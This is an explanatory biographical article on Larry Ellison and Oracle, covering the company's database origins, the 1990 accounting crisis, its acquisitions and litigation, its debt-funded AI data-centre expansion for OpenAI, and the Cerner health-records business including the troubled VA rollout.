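# Larry Ellison: Oracle, AI data centres, and his views on surveillance and health

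## Building Oracle, 1977 to 2016: the database, the 1990 crisis and the acquisitions

Lawrence Joseph "Larry" Ellison (born 17 August 1944) is an American businessman who co-founded the software company Oracle in 1977. He was its chief executive until 2014 and is still its executive chairman and chief technology officer. For most of its history, Oracle has earned most of its money from database software, which banks, airlines and governments use to keep their records. It now also builds data centres for AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Ellison often speaks publicly about how AI should be used in medicine, policing and government.

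He is by far Oracle's largest shareholder. Oracle's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2025) lists him as holding 1,158,232,353 shares on 19 September 2025, or 40.6% of the company. The next holder listed, the fund manager Vanguard, had 5.3%. Oracle's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) gives 2,880,471,000 shares outstanding in June 2026, so his stake would then have been 40.2% if he had neither bought nor sold shares since September 2025. Some sources give a figure of around 42%, which is slightly higher than the filings indicate.

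### Three programmers and $2,000

Ellison attended the University of Illinois and, for one term, the University of Chicago. He left both without a degree, moved to Berkeley, California, and worked as a programmer for several companies, including the electronics firm Ampex in the 1970s. At Ampex he reported to Bob Miner and worked on a database code-named "Oracle" for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Ed Oates, who co-founded Oracle with Ellison and Miner, had also worked at Ampex.

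Accounts differ on how the company was founded. The usual one is that Ellison, Miner and Oates founded Software Development Laboratories together in Santa Clara in June 1977. The other is that Miner left Ampex first and set up the firm with Oates and a programmer named Bruce Scott, and Ellison joined them several months later. Accounts also differ on the CIA work, which some place at Ampex and others describe as the new firm's first contract. The agency did become the firm's first customer, and it let the founders reuse the code name. Mike Humphries, an Oracle executive, recalled Miner saying that they had flipped a coin between the CIA job and an offer to write a compiler.

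The money is less disputed. Ellison put in $1,200 of the $2,000 starting capital, so even if he arrived late, he supplied 60% of the cash.

Ellison was the weakest programmer of the three founders, so he handled sales. He knew the product well enough to design the sample tables he used in customer demonstrations. Oates worked in development, and Miner ran engineering and wrote most of the database's third version himself. Miner thought it wrong to keep people at work late at night when they had families to see, and he resisted Ellison's demands on the engineers. Ellison later described him as "loyal to the people before the company". Miner led product development until 1992 and died in 1994. Oates retired in 1996, which left Ellison as the only founder still at the company.

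### What a relational database does

The idea behind the product came from Edgar F. Codd, a researcher at IBM, who published "A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks" in 1970. In the large databases of the time, records pointed to other records, and programmers had to write out the route from one to the next. If someone reorganised the storage, the program broke. Codd proposed the relational database, which keeps everything in tables and connects them only through the values they contain.

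Suppose a supplier keeps one table of customers and another of orders.

| id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alvarez | Chicago |
| 2 | Brandt | Boston |
| 3 | Chen | Chicago |

| order_no | customer_id | item |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1 | tape drive |
| 502 | 2 | terminal |
| 503 | 3 | printer |
| 504 | 1 | terminal |

Neither table alone shows what the Chicago customers have ordered, because the cities are in the first and the items in the second. In SQL, the language that IBM researchers developed for putting questions to relational databases, the request looks like this:

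```
SELECT name, item
FROM customers JOIN orders ON customers.id = orders.customer_id
WHERE city = 'Chicago';
```

In principle the database pairs every customer with every order, which makes twelve pairs. It keeps the four in which the customer numbers match, drops the one from Boston, and shows two columns of what remains:

| name | item |
|---|---|
| Alvarez | tape drive |
| Chen | printer |
| Alvarez | terminal |

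In Codd's algebra the same request is

$$\pi_{\text{name, item}}\big(\sigma_{\text{city = Chicago}}(\text{customers} \bowtie \text{orders})\big)$$

where $\bowtie$ joins the tables on the customer number, $\sigma$ selects rows and $\pi$ selects columns. Each operation takes tables in and gives a table back, so anyone can build a long question out of short ones. A real system finds a faster route than trying all twelve pairs, but the user never has to know which. That was the commercial attraction: a company could ask questions that nobody had planned for when the data went in.

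IBM built a working prototype, System R, and its researchers published articles about it, one of which Oates passed to Ellison. IBM already had a successful database of the older kind and was slow to see a business in the new one, so a tiny firm could build from IBM's published ideas and reach customers first. Ellison wanted full compatibility with System R but couldn't achieve it because IBM would not release the system's error codes.

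The firm renamed itself Relational Software and shipped its database in 1979, about two years before IBM sold a SQL product. It called this first release Oracle version 2. The usual explanation for skipping version 1 is that cautious buyers would avoid a first release. The firm took the product's name in 1983, when an industry newsletter expected revenue of about $8 million that year and twice that the next. Oracle went public in March 1986.

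### The 1990 crisis

Ellison's sales force nearly destroyed the company four years later. They pressed customers to buy as much software as possible at once, including licences the customers would not need for years. The salespeople booked the value of those future sales in the current quarter, which increased their bonuses.

A hypothetical example shows why this could not last. A customer needs $100,000 of licences now and may want another $400,000 worth over three years. The salesperson talks the customer into a deal for the whole amount, books $500,000 and collects a bonus. The customer needs nothing next quarter, so a salesperson who has to show growth must find an even bigger order elsewhere and pull that forward too. If the customer changes its mind about the later licences, most of the $500,000 was never revenue.

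Enough customers changed their minds that in 1990 Oracle was losing money and laid off about 400 people, usually reported as a tenth of its staff. It had to restate its earnings twice, and it settled class-action lawsuits from shareholders who had relied on the overstated figures when they bought stock. It came close to bankruptcy. Ellison later called the episode "an incredible business mistake", which is fair but leaves out that the bonus scheme had paid people to make it.

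Companies now report signed but unearned business separately from revenue, as backlog (in accounting terms, remaining performance obligations). This removes the bookkeeping error, but a customer who has signed for years of future purchases may still fail to go through with them.

From 1990 to 1993, while Oracle recovered, its rival Sybase was the fastest-growing database company. Sybase then sold Microsoft the rights to the Windows version of its database, which Microsoft turned into a competing product, SQL Server. Sybase soon struggled after a merger, and Informix overtook it in 1994. Informix fought Oracle in public for three years, until April 1997, when it announced a large revenue shortfall and restated its earnings. Its chief executive, Phil White, went to prison. Oracle therefore owed its lead in the late 1990s partly to its product and partly to having survived an accounting scandal,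 while Informix, its main challenger, did not survive its own. Oracle also benefited because IBM was late to release a relational database for Unix and Windows machines.

### Buying customers

Oracle had started selling business applications in the late 1980s, beginning with accounting programs that ran on its database. The early versions were weak, and many people inside the company wanted to drop them. Applications made no profit until after 2000. From about then, Ellison increasingly acquired companies that made the kinds of applications Oracle had struggled to build.

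The method depends on how companies pay for this kind of software. A customer buys a licence once, then pays an annual maintenance fee for fixes, updates and support, typically about a fifth of the licence price. On a $1 million licence, the fee is roughly $200,000 a year, so after five years the fees equal the licence price. Replacing a payroll or accounting system is slow and risky, so most customers keep paying. A company that buys a rival therefore gains continuing income with little new selling, and it can cut overlapping sales and administrative staff. It can also sell its other products to the rival's customers.

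The purchase of PeopleSoft, which made personnel and payroll software, was the model for Oracle's acquisitions. Oracle opened with a hostile bid of about $5 billion in June 2003. PeopleSoft's board fought it for a year and a half, and the US Justice Department sued to block the deal and lost. PeopleSoft gave in at $10.3 billion, and the purchase closed in January 2005. Customers had feared that Oracle would discontinue the product, but Oracle kept it going, and it still has enough users to attract hackers. *Verpfändung* (2026), a German stock-market report, mentions new attacks on PeopleSoft in September 2026.

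Sun Microsystems fits the pattern less well. Oracle competed with IBM and Hewlett-Packard to buy it, agreed to a price of about $7.4 billion in April 2009, and completed the purchase in January 2010. Sun made server computers, a business with much thinner margins than software maintenance, but it also owned the programming language Java, on which much of Oracle's own software depended, and MySQL, a free database that competed with Oracle's at the cheap end of the market.

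Oracle's largest acquisition was the health-records company Cerner, which it bought for $28.3 billion in 2022. A smaller acquisition led to a court case involving Ellison.

### NetSuite and the question of control

NetSuite sold accounting and management software over the internet to small and medium-sized businesses. In July 2016 Oracle offered $109 a share for it, or $9.3 billion in total, and the deal closed that November, according to *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation*, a case summary by Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that supplied expert evidence for the defence. Ellison owned about 28% of Oracle and more than a third of NetSuite at the time.

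Ellison owned shares in both companies, so he stood to gain from a high price for NetSuite, though his loss as an Oracle shareholder would offset most of the benefit. Assuming he held 35% of NetSuite and about 28% of Oracle, a $1 billion overpayment would earn him $350 million on his NetSuite shares and cost him about $280 million on his Oracle shares, a net gain of roughly $70 million. Oracle's other shareholders would lose about $720 million.

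Some of those shareholders sued on the company's behalf, alleging that Ellison, with help from the chief executive Safra Catz, had caused Oracle to overpay, according to the law firm Sidley's *The Final Chapter* (2025). The case went through five amended complaints and six decisions before trial. Oracle's board set up a committee to investigate the claims, which took over the suit, failed to reach a settlement and handed the case back to the plaintiffs, according to the Delaware law firm Morris James (2025).

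The case depended heavily on whether Ellison controlled Oracle. Delaware courts normally defer to a board's business decisions. If a controlling shareholder stands to benefit from a deal in a way other shareholders do not, the court may instead apply a much stricter test, "entire fairness", under which the defendants generally have to prove that both the price and the process were fair. Someone with more than half the votes plainly has control. Ellison had under 30%, so he lacked "hard control", as Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Potential Control Is Not Enough* explains. The plaintiffs had to show that he controlled the company, or at least this transaction, in some other way. He was Oracle's founder and "visionary leader", and the courts accepted that he had influence.

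The judges decided that Ellison's influence was not enough to show control. He had stepped aside from the negotiations, which Oracle's board had left to a special committee of independent directors with full power to refuse the deal. In 2023 Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock found that the committee had bargained at arm's length, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision on 21 January 2025. *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms High Bar for Proving Control by a Minority* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) highlights the ruling's statement that control by a minority shareholder is "not presumed". The judges also rejected a claim that Ellison had wrongly withheld his post-merger plans for NetSuite from Oracle's board (Reynolds, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Ruling*).

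That finding concerns one deal, made by a committee that did its job, when Ellison held 28% of Oracle. Delaware rewrote its statute in March 2025. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect a majority of the board can now count as a controller only with at least a third of the votes and managerial power to match. Ellison's stake would have fallen short of that voting threshold in 2016, but he now holds about 40%, so a court would have to look closely at his managerial power.

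### The 2014 handover

Ellison had stepped down as chief executive before the NetSuite deal. On 18 September 2014 he handed the post to Catz, who had been running the finances, and Mark Hurd, a former head of Hewlett-Packard. Oracle had hired Hurd in 2010, weeks after Hewlett-Packard's board pushed him out. Hurd died in 2019. Catz remained chief executive until September 2025, when Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia succeeded her as joint chief executives.

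Ellison became executive chairman and chief technology officer, so he remained in charge of the board's meetings and the products. He also kept his shares, and his share of the votes grew without his having to buy more on the market. Between mid-2015 and mid-2025 Oracle reduced its total number of shares by 35%, mainly by buying back its own stock. A shareholder who neither bought nor sold during that time would have seen his percentage rise by about half, from 28% to more than 40%, for example.

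Ellison holds 40.6% of Oracle's shares. Oracle points out that each share carries one vote, so his votes are proportional to his stake, unlike those of founders who hold special classes of stock. His stake is still large enough to let him call a special meeting of shareholders, which requires 20%, and to give him a majority of the votes cast whenever fewer than about 81% of the shares are voted.

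Ellison has mostly borrowed against his Oracle stake in recent years rather than sell it. Earlier share sales led to an insider-trading lawsuit, which he agreed to settle in 2005 by paying $100 million to charity in Oracle's name. In September 2026 he dropped plans to sell up to 50 million more shares, worth about $7.5 billion, before selling any of them, according to Business Standard's *Larry Ellison cancels plan to sell Oracle stock* (2026).

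As of September 2025, Ellison had pledged 346 million shares, 30% of his holding, as security for personal loans. Oracle forbids its other directors and employees to do this. The risk to other shareholders is that lenders could sell a large block of stock on the market if he failed to repay. The board committee that monitors the loans considers this risk immaterial, partly because it believes he could repay them from other assets. A year later he pledged another 67 million shares, according to *Verpfändung*. If the earlier pledges are still in place, more than a third of his Oracle stock now secures personal loans.

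## From late cloud entrant to AI data-centre builder, 2008 to December 2026

While Oracle was buying software companies, Amazon was building a business that would compete with most of them. In 2006 it began renting out computing power and storage from its own data centres, a service soon known as cloud computing. Its customers no longer had to buy servers, and many stopped buying database licences too.

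In September 2008 Ellison mocked the term "cloud computing" to financial analysts. He said it covered everything the industry already did, called the talk about it "complete gibberish", and said Oracle would change little except the wording of some advertisements. He had a point about the term, which companies were attaching to old products. He also knew the business better than most sceptics, having invested early in NetSuite and Salesforce, which both sold software online. But Oracle lost years, announcing a public cloud only in 2011, and its first attempt at renting out servers won few customers.

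From 2014, Oracle hired engineers in Seattle, many of them from Amazon and Microsoft, to rebuild its cloud service. It launched the redesigned service, now called Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), in 2016. Clay Magouyrk, one of those engineers, later ran OCI.

### Why OCI suited AI training

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers. Engineers divide the training data among many GPUs, the chips that do most of this work. Each GPU works out corrections from its share of the data, and then all of them have to average their corrections before the next step.

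If a model has 10 billion numbers and each correction takes two bytes, the corrections total 20 gigabytes. With the usual method of averaging, each GPU sends about twice that, 40 gigabytes, at every step. This takes 32 seconds over a 10-gigabit link and 0.8 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. If the calculation takes two seconds, GPUs on the slow link spend 6% of their time calculating, and those on the fast link 71%. Real systems reduce the wait somewhat by sending corrections while still calculating, but a slow network still leaves expensive chips idle.

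OCI's network used remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write straight into another's memory without involving either operating system. Oracle also rented out whole machines with none of its own software running on them. It had designed both features for large databases and scientific simulations, but they also suited AI. Rivals had fast networks too, so the design made Oracle a credible supplier but not the only one. Oracle needed few GPUs for AI work of its own, so it could rent out nearly all it could get. They were hard to get, and in September 2024 Ellison told analysts that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to dinner and begged him for more.

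### Stargate and the $300 billion contract

On 21 January 2025 Ellison appeared at the White House with President Trump, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. They announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres in the United States over four years, though the partners did not have the money in hand. Ellison said the first buildings were already going up in Texas and talked about cancer vaccines.

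Firm commitments began in July 2025, when Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts (GW) of further data-centre capacity, according to the trade publication PPC Land. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027.

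On 9 September 2025 Oracle announced that its backlog of contracted revenue not yet earned had reached $455 billion, up 359% in a year. Revenue for the quarter was up only 12%, and earnings per share had fallen slightly. Investors cared more about the backlog, and the shares rose 36% the next day to close at $328.33, adding about $100 billion to the value of Ellison's stake. For a few hours he passed Musk as the richest person in the world.

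Later that month Catz handed over to Magouyrk and Sicilia, who had run Oracle's software for particular industries. Ellison credited the two men with having committed their divisions to AI some years earlier. In October 2025 Oracle raised the five-year revenue plan for OCI that it had published only five weeks before:

| Fiscal year (ends in May) | Plan of 9 September 2025 | Plan of 16 October 2025 |
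|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| 2027 | $32 billion | $34 billion |
| 2028 | $73 billion | $77 billion |
| 2029 | $114 billion | $129 billion |
| 2030 | $144 billion | $166 billion |

OCI's revenue was $10 billion in fiscal 2025. In both versions, its revenue more than doubles in fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027, the year OpenAI's reported payments start.

### How the money moves

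Oracle usually does not own the buildings. It signs a long lease with a developer, who borrows against that lease to pay for construction. In New Mexico, Oracle's commitment helped developers borrow about $18 billion from some 20 banks, according to Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*. Oracle then fills the building with GPUs, which it pays for with borrowed money, share sales and software profits. OpenAI pays as it uses the machines, so most of the spending comes before any revenue.

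Spread evenly, $300 billion over five years is $60 billion a year. If all 4.5 GW ran for the whole period, the price would be

$$\frac{\$300\ \text{billion}}{4.5\ \text{GW} \times 5\ \text{years}} \approx \$13.3\ \text{billion per GW per year.}$$

The true price per gigawatt would be higher if some of the capacity opens late and OpenAI still pays the full $300 billion.

A simplified example illustrates the risk, using round numbers for costs rather than Oracle's actual figures. Suppose Oracle borrows $35 billion at 8% to buy chips for a one-gigawatt site and repays the principal in five equal annual instalments, plus interest. It also pays $1.5 billion a year in rent on a 15-year lease and $1 billion a year for power and staff. Over five years it takes in about $67 billion and pays out about $56 billion, so it makes $11 billion. If the customer stops paying after three years, Oracle has taken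 in $40 billion and paid out about $35 billion. It is about $5 billion ahead, but it still owes $14 billion on three-year-old chips and $18 billion in rent over the remaining 12 years. Whether it loses money then depends on whether it finds another tenant and how much that tenant pays.

By August 2026 Oracle had signed about $260 billion of data-centre leases. That month the S&P analyst Andrew Chang told Reuters that the leases run for 15 to 19 years while Oracle's customer contracts last up to five, and he called the mismatch an "absolutely key risk" (Ranganathan, *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*).

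OpenAI cannot yet pay $60 billion a year out of its own sales. Its annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The payments begin in 2027 and should grow as sites open, so comparing them with current revenue is a little unfair. In an internal presentation from July 2026, OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, and $60 billion would be only 17% of that. But the same presentation forecast that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, according to 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, which cites the Financial Times. Even if its optimistic forecasts are right, OpenAI will depend on investors and lenders to pay its suppliers.

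Oracle does not disclose how much of its backlog comes from OpenAI. A $300 billion contract would have made up 66% of the $455 billion backlog reported for August 2025 and would make up 45% of the latest figure, $664 billion. S&P's estimate that OpenAI accounted for roughly half of the $638 billion reported for May 2026 is consistent with a contract of that size. If the contract has not grown, Oracle has become less dependent on OpenAI.

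### The quarter to August 2026

In the three months to August 2026, the latest quarter Oracle has reported, cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% to $7.4 billion and total revenue rose 30% to $19.3 billion (Oracle (2026)). Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity and more than 300,000 GPUs in that quarter. It also told analysts that customers were renewing GPU rentals at a 20% premium. That is good evidence against the fear that older chips quickly become worthless, though it comes from a period when computing power was scarce.

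Capital spending was $28.5 billion, and free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, was minus $5.4 billion. Operations therefore brought in about $23 billion, nearly $4 billion more than Oracle's entire revenue for the quarter. A company can collect more cash than it earns when customers pay in advance or when it delays paying its own bills, and Oracle has been signing many contracts with prepayment. Oracle will not receive prepaid cash again when it delivers the service, so one such quarter is a poor guide to what the business will produce in a normal year.

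Some customers buy the GPUs themselves and hand them to Oracle to run, so Oracle's capital spending is lower than the size of the project would suggest. Oracle (2026) put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion by May 2026. These terms shift much of the risk to the customer. If a customer fails after supplying its own chips, Oracle still has a lease to pay but no loan on the hardware.

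### The case against Oracle's credit

Oracle's free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in May. It spent $55.7 billion on data centres and equipment that year, above its target of $50 billion. In June it forecast spending of up to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, and it expects customers to cover up to $25 billion of that. Its shares fell 8.9% in after-hours trading, Outlook Business reported.

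On 9 July 2026 the credit-rating agency S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Anything lower is junk, which many bond funds may not buy. S&P had expected Oracle's capital spending to be $60 billion for the year, and said it had underestimated what the AI business would need. It forecast that Oracle would spend $42 billion more than it took in during fiscal 2027, even after counting prepayments. It also warned that Oracle would do worse in a downturn than Amazon or Microsoft, because it has fewer AI products of its own that could use idle machines.

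S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow across the six largest cloud builders in both 2026 and 2027. But Oracle already had reported debt of $129.5 billion, about 4.3 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, while the ratios for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were below 1.

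Critics put the ratio much higher. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, calculates 9.3 and argues that Oracle's investment-grade ratings are six notches too generous. The ratio depends heavily on how one counts leases that have not begun. Leaving them out understates Oracle's burden, but adding all $260 billion at face value, which would bring the ratio to about 13, overstates it because the rent falls due over nearly two decades and the sites should earn revenue in the meantime. S&P allows for the leases and expects its own version of the ratio to peak at 4.4. It has said it could downgrade Oracle again if the ratio stays above 4.5, so Oracle has almost no margin.

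Bond investors were gloomier than the agencies. A credit default swap is insurance against a company failing to pay its debts, and its price is an annual percentage of the sum insured. For Oracle the five-year price rose from under 0.6% in late 2025 to 2.15% by the summer of 2026 and about 3% on 12 November. Prices for its large rivals were around 0.8% in the summer. A standard approximation turns the price $s$ into an annual chance of default $\lambda$:

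$$s \approx (1-R)\,\lambda$$

where $R$ is the share of their money that lenders would recover. If $R$ is 40%, a price of 3% implies a 5% chance of default each year, or about 22% over five years. That is probably too high as a forecast, because sellers of insurance want to make a profit and banks that hold a lot of Oracle-related loans will pay extra for protection. The increase is harder to explain away.

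A local dispute over the New Mexico site unsettled lenders. The state's land commissioner rejected part of the plans in the summer of 2026, and in September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, reserving the right to delay payments because of events outside its control. As Peck explains, the notice did not cancel the lease, and Oracle said the project was on schedule. But Oracle's bonds due in 2055 fell to 77 cents on the dollar, and the banks that had lent the $18 billion could not sell the loan to other investors as planned, even at 89 to 91 cents.

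### Oracle's reply

At an investor meeting on 28 October 2026, Oracle set a target of more than $225 billion in revenue for fiscal 2030, with an operating margin above 40% (Oracle, 2026). It expected positive free cash flow from the second half of fiscal 2028 and more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029. It also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new capital through fiscal 2030, apart from refinancing existing debt. Its shares rose almost 11% that day.

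Five days after promising to limit its fundraising, Oracle raised the full amount the promise allowed. It sold $10 billion of shares at $116 each and $10 billion of bonds, and its stock closed at $119.22 on 2 November, 17.5% below the close on the day of the promise, according to *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* (Ehsan, 2026). Its chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, had described the money as the last Oracle would need for this round of building. Oracle had kept its promise, but if costs went up, it could not raise more without breaking it.

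The bonds were an expensive way for Oracle to borrow. The table shows how many percentage points more interest Oracle paid than the US government, both on these bonds and on similar ones in February.

| Bond due | Amount | Interest rate | Extra over government bonds, November | Extra in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2 billion | 7.00% | 2.40 | 0.95 |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.45% | 2.75 | 1.15 |
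| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.85% | 3.05 | 1.30 |
| 2037 | $2.5 billion | 8.00% | 3.10 | 1.45 |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 8.65% | 3.35 | 1.70 |

Oracle will pay about $777 million a year in interest on these bonds. It would have paid about $160 million less if lenders had demanded only the margins they did in February.

After the sale, S&P kept Oracle at BBB- with a stable outlook. Moody's and Fitch rate it one notch higher. Moody's outlook is negative, while Fitch said it did not expect Oracle to raise much more capital.

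On 20 November Oracle said it had all the money it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract and was the first large cloud company "fully funded for this investment cycle". It added that its campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete and that it had every permit for the next, in Shackelford County. Dina (2026) noted in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle also told readers in advance that any media report to the contrary would be wrong, but didn't name any such report.

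"Fully funded" means that Oracle can pay for the building work. S&P worries most about whether OpenAI can pay Oracle, which the funding does not guarantee. The funding includes vendor financing, in which suppliers let Oracle pay later, so Oracle will still owe that money.

Oracle's earlier forecasts are a reason for caution too. In February 2026 it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, and it later said it did not intend to issue more bonds in 2026. Including the November sales, it has raised about $70 billion, $10 billion of it from bonds it had not planned to issue. It also overspent its target for fiscal 2026. In its favour, much of the extra spending followed new contracts, and revenue is growing about as fast as Oracle forecast. S&P's central forecast also has free cash flow turning positive by fiscal 2029. The two sides mainly disagree about whether demand for AI and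 OpenAI's access to investors' money will last that long.

### The bondholders' lawsuit

In September 2025, about two weeks after the OpenAI contract became public, Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds. Oracle warned in the prospectus that it "may incur additional indebtedness in the future". Bondholders including the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued in January 2026, arguing that "may" was misleading because Oracle already planned to borrow more, and that the documents hid its dependence on OpenAI. They say Oracle obtained $38 billion of loans for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin about seven weeks after the bond sale.

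On 2 December 2026, New York judge Andrew Borrok refused to dismiss the bondholders' case, according to *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026). The ruling lets the claims proceed without deciding whether they are true. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the bondholders generally need to show only that the documents contained an important misstatement or omission, not that anyone meant to deceive.

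The complaint about OpenAI looks weaker than the one about the loans. Newspapers had reported the OpenAI contract before the sale, and Reuters' *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts* (2025) shows that Moody's had publicly flagged its risks. Buyers could hardly have known about loans that Oracle had yet to announce. The case may matter most for the documents the two sides must now exchange, which could reveal the terms of the OpenAI contract.

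The defendants include Ellison, Catz and 16 banks. The 1933 Act lets investors sue a company's directors over a faulty offering document, so the bondholders' decision to name Ellison is little evidence of what he did himself.

### Ellison's part in the bet, and its cost to him

Ellison helped launch Stargate, lobbied for chips and, as chairman and largest shareholder, could probably have stopped the expansion. Others made the detailed promises. Catz and then Magouyrk presented the revenue plans, and Maxson explained the fundraising. Investors still see the expansion as partly Ellison's doing. Brad Briner, the state treasurer of North Carolina, told Reuters that Ellison had "bet the company" a few times before, and that bondholders share the losses from such bets but get little of the gains.

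Ellison has lost more on paper than anyone else. Oracle's shares closed at $107.18 on 2 December 2026, a third of their price on the day he briefly became the richest person in the world. If he still holds the 1.16 billion shares listed in September 2025, their value has fallen from $380 billion to $124 billion. The 346 million he had then pledged for personal loans have dropped from $114 billion to $37 billion, leaving his lenders with much less security. On the same assumption, the new shares have reduced his stake in Oracle from 40.6% to about 37%.

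## Health records and medicine, 2022 to 2026: Cerner and the promise of AI cures

Oracle moved into hospitals by buying Cerner for $28.3 billion. The companies agreed the deal in December 2021 and closed it on 8 June 2022. Cerner made electronic health record software, which holds a patient's history, notes, medicines, vaccinations, laboratory results and X-ray reports. Doctors also use it to order tests and refer patients, so a fault in the software can directly affect care.

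Oracle gave a commercial and a medical reason for buying Cerner when it announced the deal (Oracle, 2021). Catz, then chief executive, called healthcare the largest industry market in the world and expected Cerner to add even more growth than NetSuite had. Ellison promised software that doctors could operate by voice. Oracle cited research in which doctors spent one to two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. Cerner's main clinical system already ran on Oracle's database, so Oracle expected to modernise it quickly.

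Cerner was the second-largest supplier, with 24.4% of US acute-care hospitals in 2021, compared with 32.9% for its rival Epic. But outside government, no large health system had newly chosen Cerner since 2013, according to figures from the research firm KLAS in MedCity News' *New EMR report shows Cerner continuing to lose market share* (2022). As with PeopleSoft, Oracle was buying customers who would find it hard to leave, but this time they had a stronger competitor to switch to.

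### A database of every American's records

Days after the purchase, Ellison announced that Oracle would build a national database of patient records. He complained that a typical patient's data was split among a dozen or more databases, one for each provider. If a Californian fell ill in Cleveland, doctors there might not be able to look up his allergies or blood type.

Under the plan, hospitals would keep their own systems, and Oracle would continuously copy their records into one central database. The records would be anonymous until a patient gave a doctor the key to theirs. "You hold the key," Ellison told patients in a speech reported in Miliard's *Larry Ellison on healthcare data fragmentation*. Public health officials would see totals without names. Researchers could use the pooled records to build AI models, for example to help diagnose cancer, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle,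 Cerner plan to build national medical records database*.

Ellison cited the hospital ship that the US Navy sent to New York in 2020 as an example of bad public data, saying that nobody used it. The ship treated 182 patients, but it had 1,000 beds, so his point is still valid.

The privacy promise is harder to keep than Ellison suggested. Each patient's file needs a permanent code so that new test results can be added to it, and anyone who can link the codes to people can restore the names. Other details can also identify a patient. People under 80 have roughly 58,000 possible combinations of sex and birth date, so in a postcode area with 30,000 residents, a given resident has about a 60% chance of being the only person with his or her combination. One standard way to meet US privacy rules is to remove exact dates and at least the last two digits of the five-digit postcode, but a long medical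 history can be distinctive too.

Emergencies are also a problem, because an unconscious patient can't supply a key. Oracle could let doctors override the lock, but that would break Ellison's promise that only the patient could open the record.

The biggest obstacle was commercial, because most records were in other companies' systems. Ellison did not explain how Oracle would get them. Epic already had its own research database, Cosmos, with de-identified data on 122 million patients.

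Oracle has not built the national database. *Health data should be as global, accessible as credit cards* (Ricadela, 2024) reports that Ellison was still telling customers in October 2024 that no such system existed and that "we have to unify all of that healthcare data". By January 2026 Oracle had a research collection of more than 129 million de-identified patient records, which drug companies can study with AI. This fulfils part of his promise about research, but doctors cannot use de-identified records to look up a patient.

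### The veterans' hospitals

Oracle also inherited Cerner's most difficult customer, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which treats more than 9 million veterans. The VA had failed three times since 2001 to modernise its record system, which is now over 30 years old. In May 2018 it signed a contract with Cerner worth up to $10 billion, partly because the US military was already installing the same software.

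In October 2020, the VA hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first to switch over. When the software could not match a doctor's order to a destination, it sent the order to a queue that Cerner had not told staff about. VA's inspector general reported in July 2022 that more than 11,000 orders had ended up in the queue, and VA reviewers linked them to 149 cases of harm. One patient at risk of suicide never got a psychiatric follow-up appointment, and later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself.

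Those failures came before Oracle owned Cerner, but the problems continued. In Columbus, Ohio, a patient missed an appointment in 2022, and the software did not prompt staff to rebook it. The patient later died of an overdose. In March 2024 the inspector general concluded that the software error and inadequate mental health care had both contributed to the death. The inspector general counted 360 outages, severe slowdowns and other major faults at the first five sites, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026).

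VA stopped installing the system in April 2023, except at a hospital in North Chicago that it runs with the military. It resumed installations on 11 April 2026 at four sites in Michigan, saying it had fixed "hundreds of problems", according to MDedge's *VA Restarts EHR Rollout After Addressing Issues*. Three hospitals in Indiana followed in August. In September VA expected to have 19 sites running by the end of 2026, and it plans to add 26 in 2027. To reach all of its roughly 170 sites by 2031, it would need to average about 30 a year.

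Evidence that the software is now safe is mixed. Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, testified in September 2026 that VA had installed it at several sites without critical or high-severity issues. The military finished its own installation in 2024, so the software can work on a large scale. But *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026) reports that VA had not fully carried out 14 of GAO's 18 recommendations, including one to have independent assessors check that the system works for doctors and nurses in daily use. An association of VA doctors and dentists wants a pause until independent safety reviews take place (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*). A former Oracle employee alleges that the company laid her off for warning about poor training and unresolved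 clinical problems.

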